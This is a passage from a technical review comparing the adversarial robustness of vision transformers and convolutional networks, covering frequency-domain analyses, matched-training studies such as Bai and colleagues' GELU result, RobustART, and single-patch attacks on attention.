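Any image is a sum of wave patterns that alternate regularly between light and dark. Broad waves, called low spatial frequencies, carry large shapes and gradual shading, while narrow waves, called high spatial frequencies, carry fine texture, sharp outlines and grain. Blurring an image removes its high frequencies.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, computes how much of each wave a picture contains. For one colour channel of N×N pixels it is

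$$X(u,v) = c_u c_v \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\,\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)u}{2N}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)v}{2N}$$

where x(m,n) is a pixel value, the c are scaling constants, and u and v count the half-waves that fit down and across the picture. A channel of 224×224 pixels gives 50,176 coefficients. X(0,0) measures average brightness, and X(223,223) measures a checkerboard that alternates at nearly every pixel. The inverse transform (IDCT) rebuilds the picture exactly, so one can set some coefficients to zero and look at what remains.

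### Filtering the attack

Shao and colleagues used the DCT to find out which part of an adversarial perturbation does the damage. They ran 40 steps of PGD, subtracted the original image to isolate the perturbation, and transformed it. They then kept one region of coefficients, set the rest to zero, transformed back and added the result to the original:

$$x_{\text{freq}} = x_0 + \mathrm{IDCT}\left(\mathrm{DCT}(x_{\text{pgd}} - x_0) \odot M_f\right)$$

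The mask M_f kept either the 32×32 lowest frequencies or the 192×192 highest. At a radius of 0.01, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Network | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
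| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |

The high-frequency part of the perturbation alone harms ResNet50-32x4d nearly as much as the whole perturbation. With only that part applied, ViT-B/16 still classifies a third of the images correctly, and ViT-L/16 nearly half. The plain ViTs lack this advantage at low frequencies, where ViT-L/16 loses 29 points and ConvNeXt-S only 6.

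The row for the hybrid, ViT-B/16-Res, is the most informative. The hybrid has the same 12 attention blocks and pretraining data as ViT-B/16 but takes its tokens from ResNet features, and its results resemble those of a convolutional network. If attention smoothed away high-frequency perturbations, those 12 blocks should have protected the hybrid too. The processing before the first attention block seems to matter more. Cutting the image into patches is not enough to protect a model either, since MLP-Mixer does that and still falls to 6.7%.

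Shao and colleagues also displayed the features from each network's first block. Edges and lines were obvious in the ResNets and hard to find in ViT-B/16. But they had enlarged the ViT's input to 1,792×1,792 pixels, eight times the normal width, to get feature maps of equal size. Each 16×16 patch therefore covered only 2×2 pixels of the normal-size image, an area that contains little fine structure.

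### What the filter leaves out

A more serious weakness of the filtered attack is that PGD optimizes the whole perturbation before the filter removes most of it. The remainder is therefore not the most harmful attack within its frequency band, and a network that withstands it may fail against a perturbation optimized for that band.

The low-frequency results suggest that the attack may be failing. When Shao and colleagues raised the radius from 0.01 to 0.1, the accuracy of ResNet50-32x4d under the low-frequency remainder rose from 59.0% to 61.5%. Athalye and colleagues list a larger radius that brings no more success among the warning signs of a failing attack.

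The two bands also differ greatly in size. The low region holds 1,024 coefficients, about 2% of the total, and the high region holds 36,864, about 73%. The remaining quarter of the coefficients, which are low in one direction and high in the other, belong to neither region. If PGD spread its perturbation evenly over all frequencies, the part left after filtering would have an ℓ2 norm six times as large in the high region as in the low one. Comparing networks within a column is therefore safer than comparing columns. Even comparisons within a column are less certain for ConvNeXt and MLP-Mixer, because it is unclear which attack produced those two rows. The unfiltered results that Shao and colleagues list beside the filtered ones match their AutoAttack figures for these networks instead of their PGD figures.

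A fairer test keeps the perturbation within a chosen frequency band throughout the attacker's search. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) did this with PGD on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. At a radius of 8/255 on 400 samples, low-frequency attacks succeeded 79.0% of the time and high-frequency attacks 82.25%. The study was not designed to compare architectures, and its radius is large, but it shows that an attacker limited to low frequencies can do nearly as well as one limited to high frequencies.

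### Filtering the images

Benz and colleagues tested the models on filtered images, without an attack. When they removed high frequencies, the accuracy of convolutional networks fell more sharply than that of ViTs. A ResNet-50 with extra pretraining was more accurate than ViT-L/16 under mild blurring but less accurate under strong blurring. When they removed low frequencies, the accuracy of ViTs fell fastest. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports a similar ImageNet test, in which convolutional networks also depended more on high-frequency texture.

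However, transformers also differ from one another. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) compared ViT-B with Swin and two other transformers that use several image scales or convolution-like operations. All four did about equally well on low-frequency content, but ViT-B did worse than the other three on high-frequency content. This fits Swin's poor results under AutoAttack in 2021.

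MLP-Mixer fits the frequency explanation less well. In the filtering tests of Benz and colleagues, it behaved like a convolutional network. But a PGD attack at 0.3 of a grey level fooled Mixer-B/16 on 63.4% of images, about as often as the pretrained ViT-B/16 and far less often than ResNet-50. The attack fooled a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet slightly more often, on 68.3% of images. A network can evidently depend on high frequencies and still resist small perturbations about as well as a ViT. Benz and colleagues describe their attempt at an explanation as limited.

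### Attention as a low-pass filter

A low-pass filter lets low frequencies through and weakens high ones. The argument that attention is such a filter starts from the softmax, which makes each token's output a weighted average. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 10, and each token's output weights its own value by 0.6 and the other's by 0.4. The values become 4 and 6 after one round, and 4.8 and 5.2 after two. The average stays at 5 while the difference shrinks from 10 to 2 to 0.4.

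Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved that every softmax matrix A has this property:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{\lVert \mathrm{HC}[A^t z]\rVert_2}{\lVert \mathrm{DC}[A^t z]\rVert_2} = 0$$

Here z holds the value of one feature at every token, DC is the part of z that is the same at every token, and HC is the rest. The proof uses a classical theorem about positive matrices. The constant vector keeps its size when multiplied by A, and every other component eventually shrinks. The result also holds when each layer has a different matrix.

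However, besides multiplying by A, a transformer block adds the unsmoothed tokens back through a shortcut around the attention layer. Wang and colleagues show that when this shortcut is included, their bound no longer forces the differences to shrink. They argue that extra heads can only slow the smoothing. But two heads whose output weights have opposite signs can subtract a blurred copy of the tokens from a sharper one, which is how photo editors sharpen a picture.

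Wang and colleagues regarded smoothing as a defect that keeps very deep ViTs from improving. Their remedy, AttnScale, splits the attention matrix into a uniform average and a remainder, and multiplies the remainder by a learned factor. AttnScale and a companion method raised accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points. Attacking the same ViT with and without AttnScale would directly test whether smoothing protects a network.

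This theory and the filtered attack also concern patterns of different sizes. The high-frequency region of Shao and colleagues starts at 32 half-waves per side, so its wavelengths are 14 pixels or less and a full wave fits inside a single 16×16 patch. Attention averages over patches, and the fastest alternation that a row of 14 patches can represent has a period of 32 pixels, which counts as a low frequency in the filtered attack. The linear map that turns patches into tokens encodes or discards the finer patterns before attention begins.

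Averaging could still help indirectly if a fine perturbation pushes the tokens in unrelated directions, as random noise does, because the pushes partly cancel. But a white-box attacker computes gradients through the averaging and can choose a perturbation that pushes many tokens the same way.

In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) measured the strength of high frequencies in the feature maps after each layer of a trained ViT and a trained ResNet. Attention layers almost always reduced the high frequencies, except early in the ViT, where they increased them. The MLPs between attention layers increased them, as did the ResNet's convolutions. Park and Kim also note that Wang and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that whole attention blocks smooth their input.

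Their study has a clear advantage over the 2021 studies because they trained both networks with the same DeiT-style recipe. They added random noise from one narrow frequency band at a time. The ResNet lost more accuracy to high-frequency noise, and the ViT lost more to low-frequency noise. This is the best evidence here that the two architectures rely on different frequencies even when trained the same way. Because the noise was random, the result is much weaker evidence about adversarial attacks.

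### Attacks on magnitude and phase

If convolutional networks are weak at high frequencies, attacks on pixel values may favour transformers simply because such attacks tend to produce high-frequency changes. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, tested this by attacking the waves directly. They used the Fourier transform, which describes each wave by a magnitude M (its strength) and a phase φ (the position of its crests). Their attacked image is

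$$X' = \mathrm{clip}_{0,1}\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left\{\mathrm{clip}_{0,\infty}(M \otimes \delta_{\text{mag}})\, e^{j(\phi + \delta_{\text{phase}})}\right\} + \delta_{\text{pixel}}\right)$$

A magnitude attack optimizes only δ_mag, a phase attack only δ_phase and a pixel attack only δ_pixel. All three are optimized for a high classification loss and the smallest possible ℓ2 change to the image. The researchers measured the change by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a higher value means a weaker attack. The typical change is about 2.6 grey levels per pixel value at 40 decibels and about 0.8 at 50 decibels.

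The pixel attack was most effective against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the phase attack against the ViTs and Swin-B. The ranking of the networks therefore depended on the attack. Where attacks mostly succeeded, the transformers did as well as or better than the ResNets under the pixel attack, but worse under the magnitude and phase attacks. But above roughly 45 to 50 decibels, the ResNets were weaker than every transformer under the pixel attack, and the ViTs roughly matched the ResNets under the other two attacks.

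Two further experiments support the link between transformers and phase. Kim and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another and recorded which image's class the network chose. ViT-B chose the class of the phase image 33.92% of the time, and ResNet-50 only 2.04%. The researchers also restricted the phase attack to narrow frequency bands. The version limited to the highest frequencies was the weakest against ViT-B, but against ResNet-50 it was stronger than an attack on all frequencies.

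The last result should be impossible if the search works properly, because an attack that can use all frequencies can also use only the high ones. The same objection applies to the main finding. The pixel attack can change every pixel freely, so it can produce any image that the phase attack can, with the same PSNR. A perfect pixel attack would therefore never do worse than the phase attack at the same PSNR. The pixel attack did worse on ViTs, so its search missed adversarial examples that existed. The search used a fixed learning rate of 0.005, which is more than one grey level, and stopped when the loss failed to improve for five steps in a row.

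On this reading, the study is stronger evidence that transformers are hard to attack through their pixels than that they are especially vulnerable to phase changes. Kim and colleagues' own explanation supports this. They moved an image in a straight line towards its adversarial version and measured how sharply the network's features changed direction. On ViT-B and Swin-B, the features changed direction sharply for pixel attacks, which makes the gradient a poor predictor of the effect of the next step, but hardly at all for phase attacks. Weak pixel attacks may therefore have made transformers look more robust than they were in some of the 2021 comparisons, although plain ViTs kept their lead at a radius of 0.001 under AutoAttack, which searches much more thoroughly.

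*PhaseAT* (2026) trains networks on medical images with phases shifted adversarially, up to a maximum angle, and magnitudes unchanged. The aim is to improve accuracy on images from new sources rather than resistance to attacks. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) repeats the conclusion that ViTs are especially vulnerable to phase changes but adds no new experiments.

### Cause or correlate?

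Shao and colleagues report a high correlation between a network's use of high-frequency features and its robustness, and their results support this. When the ten networks they tested with filtered perturbations are ranked by accuracy against only the high-frequency part, at radius 0.001, the order is nearly the same as under AutoAttack, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the high-frequency part makes up much of an ordinary PGD perturbation, so a network that resists the full perturbation will usually resist this part too, whatever the reason for its robustness.

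Spectral importance scores avoid this circularity because they measure a network's use of each frequency band without attacking the network. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2024) treats the bands as players in a cooperative game and divides the network's predictive power among them by Shapley values. A band's Shapley value is the average amount it adds, taken over every order in which the bands could join. Suppose a network scores 60 with low frequencies alone, 20 with high frequencies alone and 70 with both. The low band adds 60 if it joins first and 50 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 55. The high band's value is 15, and the two values add up to 70.

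*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) combines these credits into a single spectral robustness score and reports that the score correlates with error rates under adversarial attack. This correlation is better evidence than the filtered attack, but it does not establish causation.

Changing the frequencies that a network learns from comes closer to a causal test. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan trained one ResNet-18 on images that kept only the low frequencies of the labelled picture and another on images that kept only the high ones, filling in the rest from other training images. Both networks reached high training accuracy, but the low-frequency one generalized better and was more robust. The frequencies a network uses therefore seem to affect its robustness even when the architecture is fixed. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the high-frequency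 network generalized poorly even without an attack.

Training can also change a transformer's frequency profile. Kim and colleagues found that a DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network was, like a ResNet, more vulnerable to pixel attacks than to phase attacks. A DeiT-S trained without this imitation was, like the other transformers, more vulnerable to phase attacks.

Reliance on fine patterns is therefore probably one cause of weakness at very small perturbation radii, and convolutional networks with standard training tend to rely on these patterns more. The MLP-Mixer results show that there are other causes, and nobody has shown that attention removes this reliance.

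### After adversarial training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks with standard training. Mondal and Jagtap's review attributes the advantage that Shao and colleagues found for ViTs under AutoAttack to "frequency-aware adversarial training", but those networks had no adversarial training.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested adversarially trained networks as well as standard ones in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They made adversarial examples at 8/255 on small images, removed all but the lowest frequencies, and then gradually restored the higher ones. Standard convolutional networks at first classified blurred adversarial images as accurately as blurred ordinary ones. Their accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40% as detail returned and then fell to zero, so the harm came from the middle and high frequencies.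 For ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, accuracy was already 10 to 20 points lower on adversarial images than on ordinary ones when only the lowest frequencies were present.

Adversarial training brought the convolutional networks closer to the transformers' pattern. In a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10 trained on PGD examples, the low and middle frequencies caused the harm. This would be expected if training at a realistic radius makes a network ignore fine patterns that an attacker can easily overwrite. It also suggests that any advantage a standard ViT gains from ignoring fine patterns should shrink once both families are trained on adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained transformer, so the comparison is incomplete.

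The frequency account is also a poor guide to designing a robust transformer. Convolutional stems make transformers more robust under adversarial training, even though results from the filtered attack seemed to be a reason to avoid them. In that attack, convolutional features at the input made a ViT far more sensitive to high frequencies.

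## Comparisons with matched model size and training

Most of the 2021 studies compared public checkpoints that differed in size, data and training as well as architecture. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that such studies typically compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, with ViT-B, which has about 86 million. They trained a more closely matched pair of networks and found that one change to the convolutional network made the two equally robust. Other teams also tried to compare the families fairly but got different results, partly because they matched the networks on different factors.

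### DeiT-S against ResNet-50

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million parameters. They trained both networks only on ImageNet, for 100 epochs (passes over the data). That is the usual length for a ResNet but only a third of the usual length for DeiT, so they dropped three of DeiT's regularization methods. Clean accuracy was 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

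After this standard training, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. The transformer's lead was much smaller than the one Shao and colleagues found between public checkpoints, where DeiT-S kept 30.2% at the same radius and ResNet50-32x4d kept 13.2%. At the more usual radius of 4/255, both of Bai and colleagues' networks fell to 0%, so a comparison there requires adversarial training.

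The team therefore trained both networks on adversarial examples at 4/255, using a single PGD step to make each one. They tested them on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. PGD-5 and PGD-100 are attacks with 5 and 100 steps, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD-5 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 38.70 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
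| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 44.01 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 43.95 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

ResNet-50 with ReLU, its standard activation function, trailed DeiT-S by nine points under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with GELU, which transformers use by default, reduced the difference to 0.01 points, or five images. Agreement that close is partly luck, since two training runs of the same network often differ by more. But the nine-point gain is far too large to be luck, and clean accuracy did not fall.

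### Why a smooth activation helps

The two functions are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. They look similar when plotted, but their slopes behave differently near zero. ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones. The slope of GELU is Φ(x) + xφ(x), with φ the normal density, and it changes gradually. When a unit's input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while that of GELU rises from 0.42 to 0.58.

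Adversarial training uses these slopes both to compute the attack and to update the network's weights. The attack computes a gradient at one point and then takes a step, which works well only if the gradient stays roughly the same along the way. A ReLU unit that is off at the starting point contributes nothing to the gradient, even if the step would switch it on. The attack can then miss more harmful perturbations, so the network trains on weaker examples than the perturbation limit allows. A GELU unit near zero already contributes partly to the gradient, so the gradient better predicts the effect of the step. This matters most for one-step attacks, which cannot recompute the gradient after moving.

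Adversarial training also updates the weights using the gradient of the loss at the adversarial example. Where the activation function's slope jumps, a slight change in the image or the weights can alter this gradient abruptly, which makes successive updates less consistent. A smooth activation function reduces these abrupt changes.

Cihang Xie, one of the team, and other colleagues had argued in 2020 that ReLU weakens adversarial training because it is not smooth. Bai and colleagues adopt that explanation without testing it separately. In their results, the ReLU network loses another 6.4 points when the attack goes from 5 to 100 steps, while the GELU network loses only 3.7, as one would expect if short attacks work better on smooth networks. This is only weak support for the explanation, because the two networks also differ in how robust they are.

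### What the study held equal

Bai and colleagues used quite different training recipes for the two networks, although they describe their setup as unified. Both networks had the same data, number of epochs, training attack and attack radius. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate that fell tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and no heavy augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, with a smoothly falling learning rate and three kinds of heavy augmentation. The team had to phase in the augmentation gradually to keep adversarial training from failing.

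They did try to bring the recipes closer together. When they trained ResNet-50 on adversarial examples with AdamW, training collapsed. With heavy augmentation it became very unstable and sometimes collapsed too. The abstract says that convolutional networks match transformers if they "properly adopt Transformers' training recipes", but in this test ResNet-50 adopted only the activation function. (Heavy augmentation did help it in a separate test against patch attacks.)

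The activation function, a design choice unrelated to attention, made a nine-point difference in the experiment, as large as the gap between the families. This doesn't show that architecture is unimportant, because the activation function is part of the architecture.

The comparison doesn't include a DeiT-S with ReLU. If its accuracy under AutoAttack also fell to about 26%, the two architectures would look equally robust at this size. If it fell much less, something in the transformer would be compensating for the drawbacks of ReLU.

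The same study found that DeiT-S performed much better than ResNet-50 on natural distribution shifts, such as corrupted images, altered textures and unusual photographs, and that no change of optimizer, schedule or augmentation closed the gap. Bai and colleagues attributed the difference to the transformer's "self-attention-like" architecture.

Two of them soon helped to overturn that explanation. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) trained every network with DeiT's standard 300-epoch recipe and gave convolutional networks a patch stem, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalization layers. The best of these scored 45.9% on a benchmark of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, against 41.9% for DeiT-S, and it also did better on sketches, altered textures and corruptions. These tests involve no attacker, but they expose a weakness in any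 study that uses ResNet-50 to represent all convolutional networks, because a gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S may not be due to the difference between convolution and attention.

### RobustART and the opposite ranking

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, reached the opposite conclusion about adversarial examples. Their benchmark, RobustART, covers 49 architectures from 15 families, all trained on ImageNet under "aligned settings", with 100 epochs, the same type of learning-rate schedule, and light augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). They ran nine attacks at three strengths each, with ℓ∞ radii of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. They concluded that, at comparable sizes, transformers are the most robust to adversarial examples, followed by MLP-Mixers and then convolutional networks. Convolutional networks were the most robust to natural noise.

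This ranking comes from networks with standard training, which explains most of the conflict. The worst-case score of ViT-B/16, which counts an image as lost if any of the attacks succeeds, was 22.3% at the smallest radii, 0.06% at the middle ones and zero at the largest. Bai and colleagues also found the transformer ahead after standard training at a very small radius, but at 4/255 no images were still classified correctly. The tie they reported appeared only after adversarial training and the switch to GELU. The order also depends on the radius within RobustART, where DeiT models beat ResNeXts (ResNets whose convolutions work in parallel groups) under PGD at 0.5/255 but lost to them at 2/255.

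The light augmentation also lowered the transformers' accuracy on clean images. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% clean accuracy, ten points below the much smaller ResNet-50. With DeiT's full recipe it reached 75.1%, but its worst-case score at the smallest radii fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. Tang and colleagues report that augmentation lowered this score for most networks they tested.

The score is one minus the attacks' success rate, which probably explains part of that drop. It must be a share of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, because one adversarially trained ViT scored 75.8% with a clean accuracy of only 74.7%. A network with low clean accuracy is therefore tested only on the easier images. Out of all images, the ViT trained with light augmentation classified about 14.8% correctly under attack and the one trained with the full recipe about 14.0%, so the two were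 almost equally robust.

The transformer still leads after this correction. WideResNet-101-2, a large convolutional network, had a worst-case score of 9.6%, and its score as a share of all images must be lower.

Tang and colleagues also did not fully match the training settings. They trained the convolutional networks with SGD, but used AdamW for the transformers and MLP-Mixers, which would have failed to train with SGD. In a separate test, AdamW usually made ResNets less robust, but it raised the PGD score of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, from 11.4% to 21.6%. Some of the difference between families could therefore come from the optimizer, although the ResNet results suggest that training every network with AdamW would have widened the transformers' lead over the larger convolutional networks.

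The team also tried adversarial training on a few networks. It reduced clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8% for ResNet-50 but only from 66.6% to 60.1% for ViT-B/16, and the team concluded that transformers gain more from it. This does not contradict the tie with GELU, because Bai and colleagues also found a clear lead for the transformer when ResNet-50 kept its standard ReLU.

### Swin and ResNet on small datasets

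Matching the size of the networks doesn't guarantee a consistent winner even after adversarial training. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, trained transformers and convolutional networks at a radius of 8/255 on two small datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes, with much larger pictures than CIFAR-10. The transformers had first learned ImageNet in the ordinary way. Accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent, were:

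| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 million | 49.02 | 61.0 |
| DeiT-S | about 22 million | 47.40 | 63.4 |
| Swin-Ti | 27.5 million | 43.98 | 71.8 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 66.9 million | 51.33 | 62.0 |
| Swin-S | 48.8 million | 44.88 | 73.8 |

ResNet-50 beat Swin-Ti by five points on CIFAR-10 but lost to it by almost eleven on Imagenette. The larger pair of models showed the same reversal. Mo and colleagues suggest that Swin's design suits high-resolution images, which contain objects at several scales, but loses this advantage on tiny images.

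They present the result as a comparison of transformers with convolutional networks, but the large gaps occur with Swin. DeiT-S, a plain transformer nearly the same size as ResNet-50, which they tested in another experiment with the same transformer recipe, is 1.6 points behind ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points ahead on Imagenette. All the Imagenette figures are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images. With so few images, a two-point difference could easily be chance, but a ten-point difference could not. The plain transformer and ResNet-50 therefore perform about equally here, as they did on ImageNet.

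The small CIFAR-10 test by Shao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They also used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes a network when its predictions for an image and its adversarial version differ. Under AutoAttack, the ViT's accuracy was then 49.2% and WideResNet-34-10's was 49.3%.

Mo and colleagues trained the transformers with a recipe they had tuned over a series of experiments, but they trained the convolutional networks with a default one. The tuning probably explains only a little of Swin's lead on Imagenette, since adding MixUp and CutMix raised Swin-B there by just 0.6 points and ViT-B by 2.8. The activation function could matter more. If "default" means that the ResNets kept ReLU, they lacked a change of activation that had added nine points on ImageNet. But the same ResNets won on CIFAR-10, which ReLU cannot explain.

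On the full ImageNet, the gap was small. Swin-B had 38.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38.14% for WideResNet-50-2, then the best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard.

### What counts as a fair comparison

Shao and colleagues argued for tuning each network separately, rather than using a common setup as Bai and colleagues did. They also did this when they trained models themselves. In their CIFAR-10 test, they gave the ViT a smaller weight decay than the convolutional networks because the ViT could not fit the training data with the larger value.

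Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, share this view of training but reached a different conclusion about the model families. They compared public versions of ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and Big Transfer ResNets, almost all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and kept each model's original training recipe. No family was consistently best at handling shifted images, detecting unfamiliar ones, or giving reliable confidence scores. They ran no adversarial attacks, so their results don't show whether transformers resist them better. Their criticisms of matched comparisons are still relevant here.

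One objection is that Bai and colleagues weakened DeiT-S by cutting its training to 100 epochs and removing parts of its recipe. Their own figures support this. With 300 epochs, DeiT-S reached 79.9% clean accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 78.1%, so the models' equal clean accuracy in the main experiment depended on the shorter training. Bai and colleagues used the longer training only to test natural distribution shifts, so their results don't show whether a fully trained DeiT-S would also have tied with ResNet-50 under attack.

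Their second objection is to matching networks by parameter count. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have a little over 300 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 takes about four times as much computation because it cuts the image into smaller patches. Pinto and colleagues also tried two theoretical measures of a network's complexity and found them no better for comparing families. The objection to parameter counts is weaker for DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are close in computation as well as in parameters. According to Wang, Bai and colleagues, they need 4.6 and 4.1 billion operations per image.

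Pinto and colleagues also warn against crediting self-attention whenever a transformer does well. In one experiment they joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to identify the class. Scrambling the photographs in the test images left all 13 networks above 95% accuracy, but scrambling the digits reduced every network to about 50%, which is chance. The transformers had learned the easier half, the digit, and ignored the photograph, just as the convolutional networks had, even though attention can relate every part of an image to every other.

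When models are tuned separately, even the way test images are prepared can favour one of them. Pinto and colleagues replaced standard cropping and scaling with the settings recommended for each model. This raised the smallest Big Transfer network's accuracy on a set of difficult photographs from 11.0% to 26.9%, above that of ViT-B/16, which stayed at about 24%.

Tang and colleagues conclude the opposite from similar evidence, arguing that a fair comparison must train every network with the same techniques. They found that no training technique improves every architecture, and that some help one network and harm another. But if a technique's effect depends on the architecture, then no single setting is neutral, and the choice of setting can determine which network appears more robust.

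The adversarial training runs of Bai and colleagues show how much can depend on this choice. These are the results under PGD-100:

| Network | With ResNet's recipe | With DeiT's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | 32.3% | collapses with AdamW, unstable with heavy augmentation |
| ResNet-50, GELU | 40.3% | not reported |
| DeiT-S, GELU | 31.9% | 40.3% |

The result depends on the training recipe, and one could defend any of three comparisons as fair. When both networks use ResNet's recipe, ResNet-50 with GELU beats DeiT-S by more than eight points, and even the ReLU version matches DeiT-S. When both use DeiT's recipe, DeiT-S wins because the ordinary ResNet-50 barely trains. When each uses the recipe that suits it, DeiT-S leads the ReLU ResNet-50 by eight points and ties with the GELU version.

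Training both architectures with a common recipe measures the effect of swapping one for the other while everything else stays fixed, but the result holds only for that recipe. Comparing separately tuned checkpoints helps a user choose among existing models. Finding out which architecture can be made more robust would require searching for a good recipe for each, with equal effort, and comparing the best results.

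None of these studies carefully tuned training for both families. Bai and colleagues increased augmentation gradually to make adversarial training work for DeiT-S, but describe no similar attempt for ResNet-50. Mo and colleagues tuned only the transformers. They also found that SGD works better than AdamW for adversarial training of pretrained transformers on small datasets, whereas Bai and colleagues had attributed part of DeiT-S's poor result on ImageNet to SGD. Researchers had not yet agreed on which training recipe suits a transformer. Later, larger comparisons on ImageNet tuned both families more carefully.

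## Attacks on single patches and on attention

In 2021 and 2022 several groups found that transformers did worse than ResNets under patch attacks, which can change a small area of the image by any amount. This held even when the area was a single square of 16×16 pixels, the size of one token. The groups suspected that self-attention was the cause. Later attacks showed that an ordinary ResNet is hardly safer when the attacker can also choose where the square goes.

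### How one token can dominate

In a ViT, the softmax determines how much each token draws on every other. Suppose a token gives all 197 tokens the same score, so that each receives 1/197 of its attention, or 0.5%. If one score then rises by s and the others stay the same, the weight of that token becomes

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 196}$$

The weight is 1.4% for s = 1, 43% for s = 5 and 99% for s = 10. At s = 10, the other 196 tokens share less than 1% of the weight, so the attention output is almost entirely one token's value. If an attacker achieves this for most tokens at once, that attention head's output contains almost nothing from the rest of the image.

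In a convolutional network, changing one patch affects only nearby positions in the early layers. This gives only partial protection, because the features at those positions can become very large and dominate the average that ResNet-50 takes over all positions at the end.

### A test with matched training

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared DeiT-small with ResNet-50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet-18. They trained both ResNets with exactly the DeiT recipe, so heavy augmentation could not favour one side. Their attack filled one or more token squares with random noise and then adjusted the noise over 10,000 steps to raise the classification loss. For comparison, they also applied natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, to some of the squares. The fooling rate is the share of images that a network misclassifies after the change, out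 of those that both networks had classified correctly:

| Squares changed | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2, adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| 4, adversarial | 100% | 87.2% |
| 96, natural corruption | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| all 196, natural corruption | 38.9% | 49.8% |

The transformer was twice as easy to fool with a single adversarial patch as the convolutional network, but it was more robust to natural corruption. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which can give little weight to a corrupted patch but can also give a lot of weight to a patch that an attacker has designed to attract it.

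They looked for signs of this in gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the class score. On DeiT-small, the adversarial square held 2.0% of the total gradient, about four times its share of the image's area. On ResNet-50 it held 0.4%, slightly less than its share. The difference fits the explanation, but 98% of the gradient on DeiT-small lay outside the square.

Cutting the image into square patches is not enough to cause the weakness. MLP-Mixer uses the same patches but no attention, and its base version had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to that of ResNet-50. Swin, which restricts attention to small windows, also did about as well as the convolutional networks. LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, fell between the convolutional networks and the standard vision transformers.

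The position of the square mattered much more for ResNets than for transformers. On ResNet-18, squares near the centre succeeded most often, even when the main object was in a corner, whereas on DeiT-tiny all positions were about equally vulnerable. Transformers were easier to fool when the square lined up with a single token. When Gu and colleagues put the square at a random position, where it could cover parts of several tokens, the fooling rate of DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%.

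Gu and colleagues propose dividing the attention scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. In the example above, T = 2 reduces the lead from 10 to 5 and the attacker's weight from 99% to 43%. They report that this made DeiT more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. However, their attack maximized only the classification loss, so they did not test the remedy against an attacker who aims for a larger lead in the scores.

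### Patch-Fool

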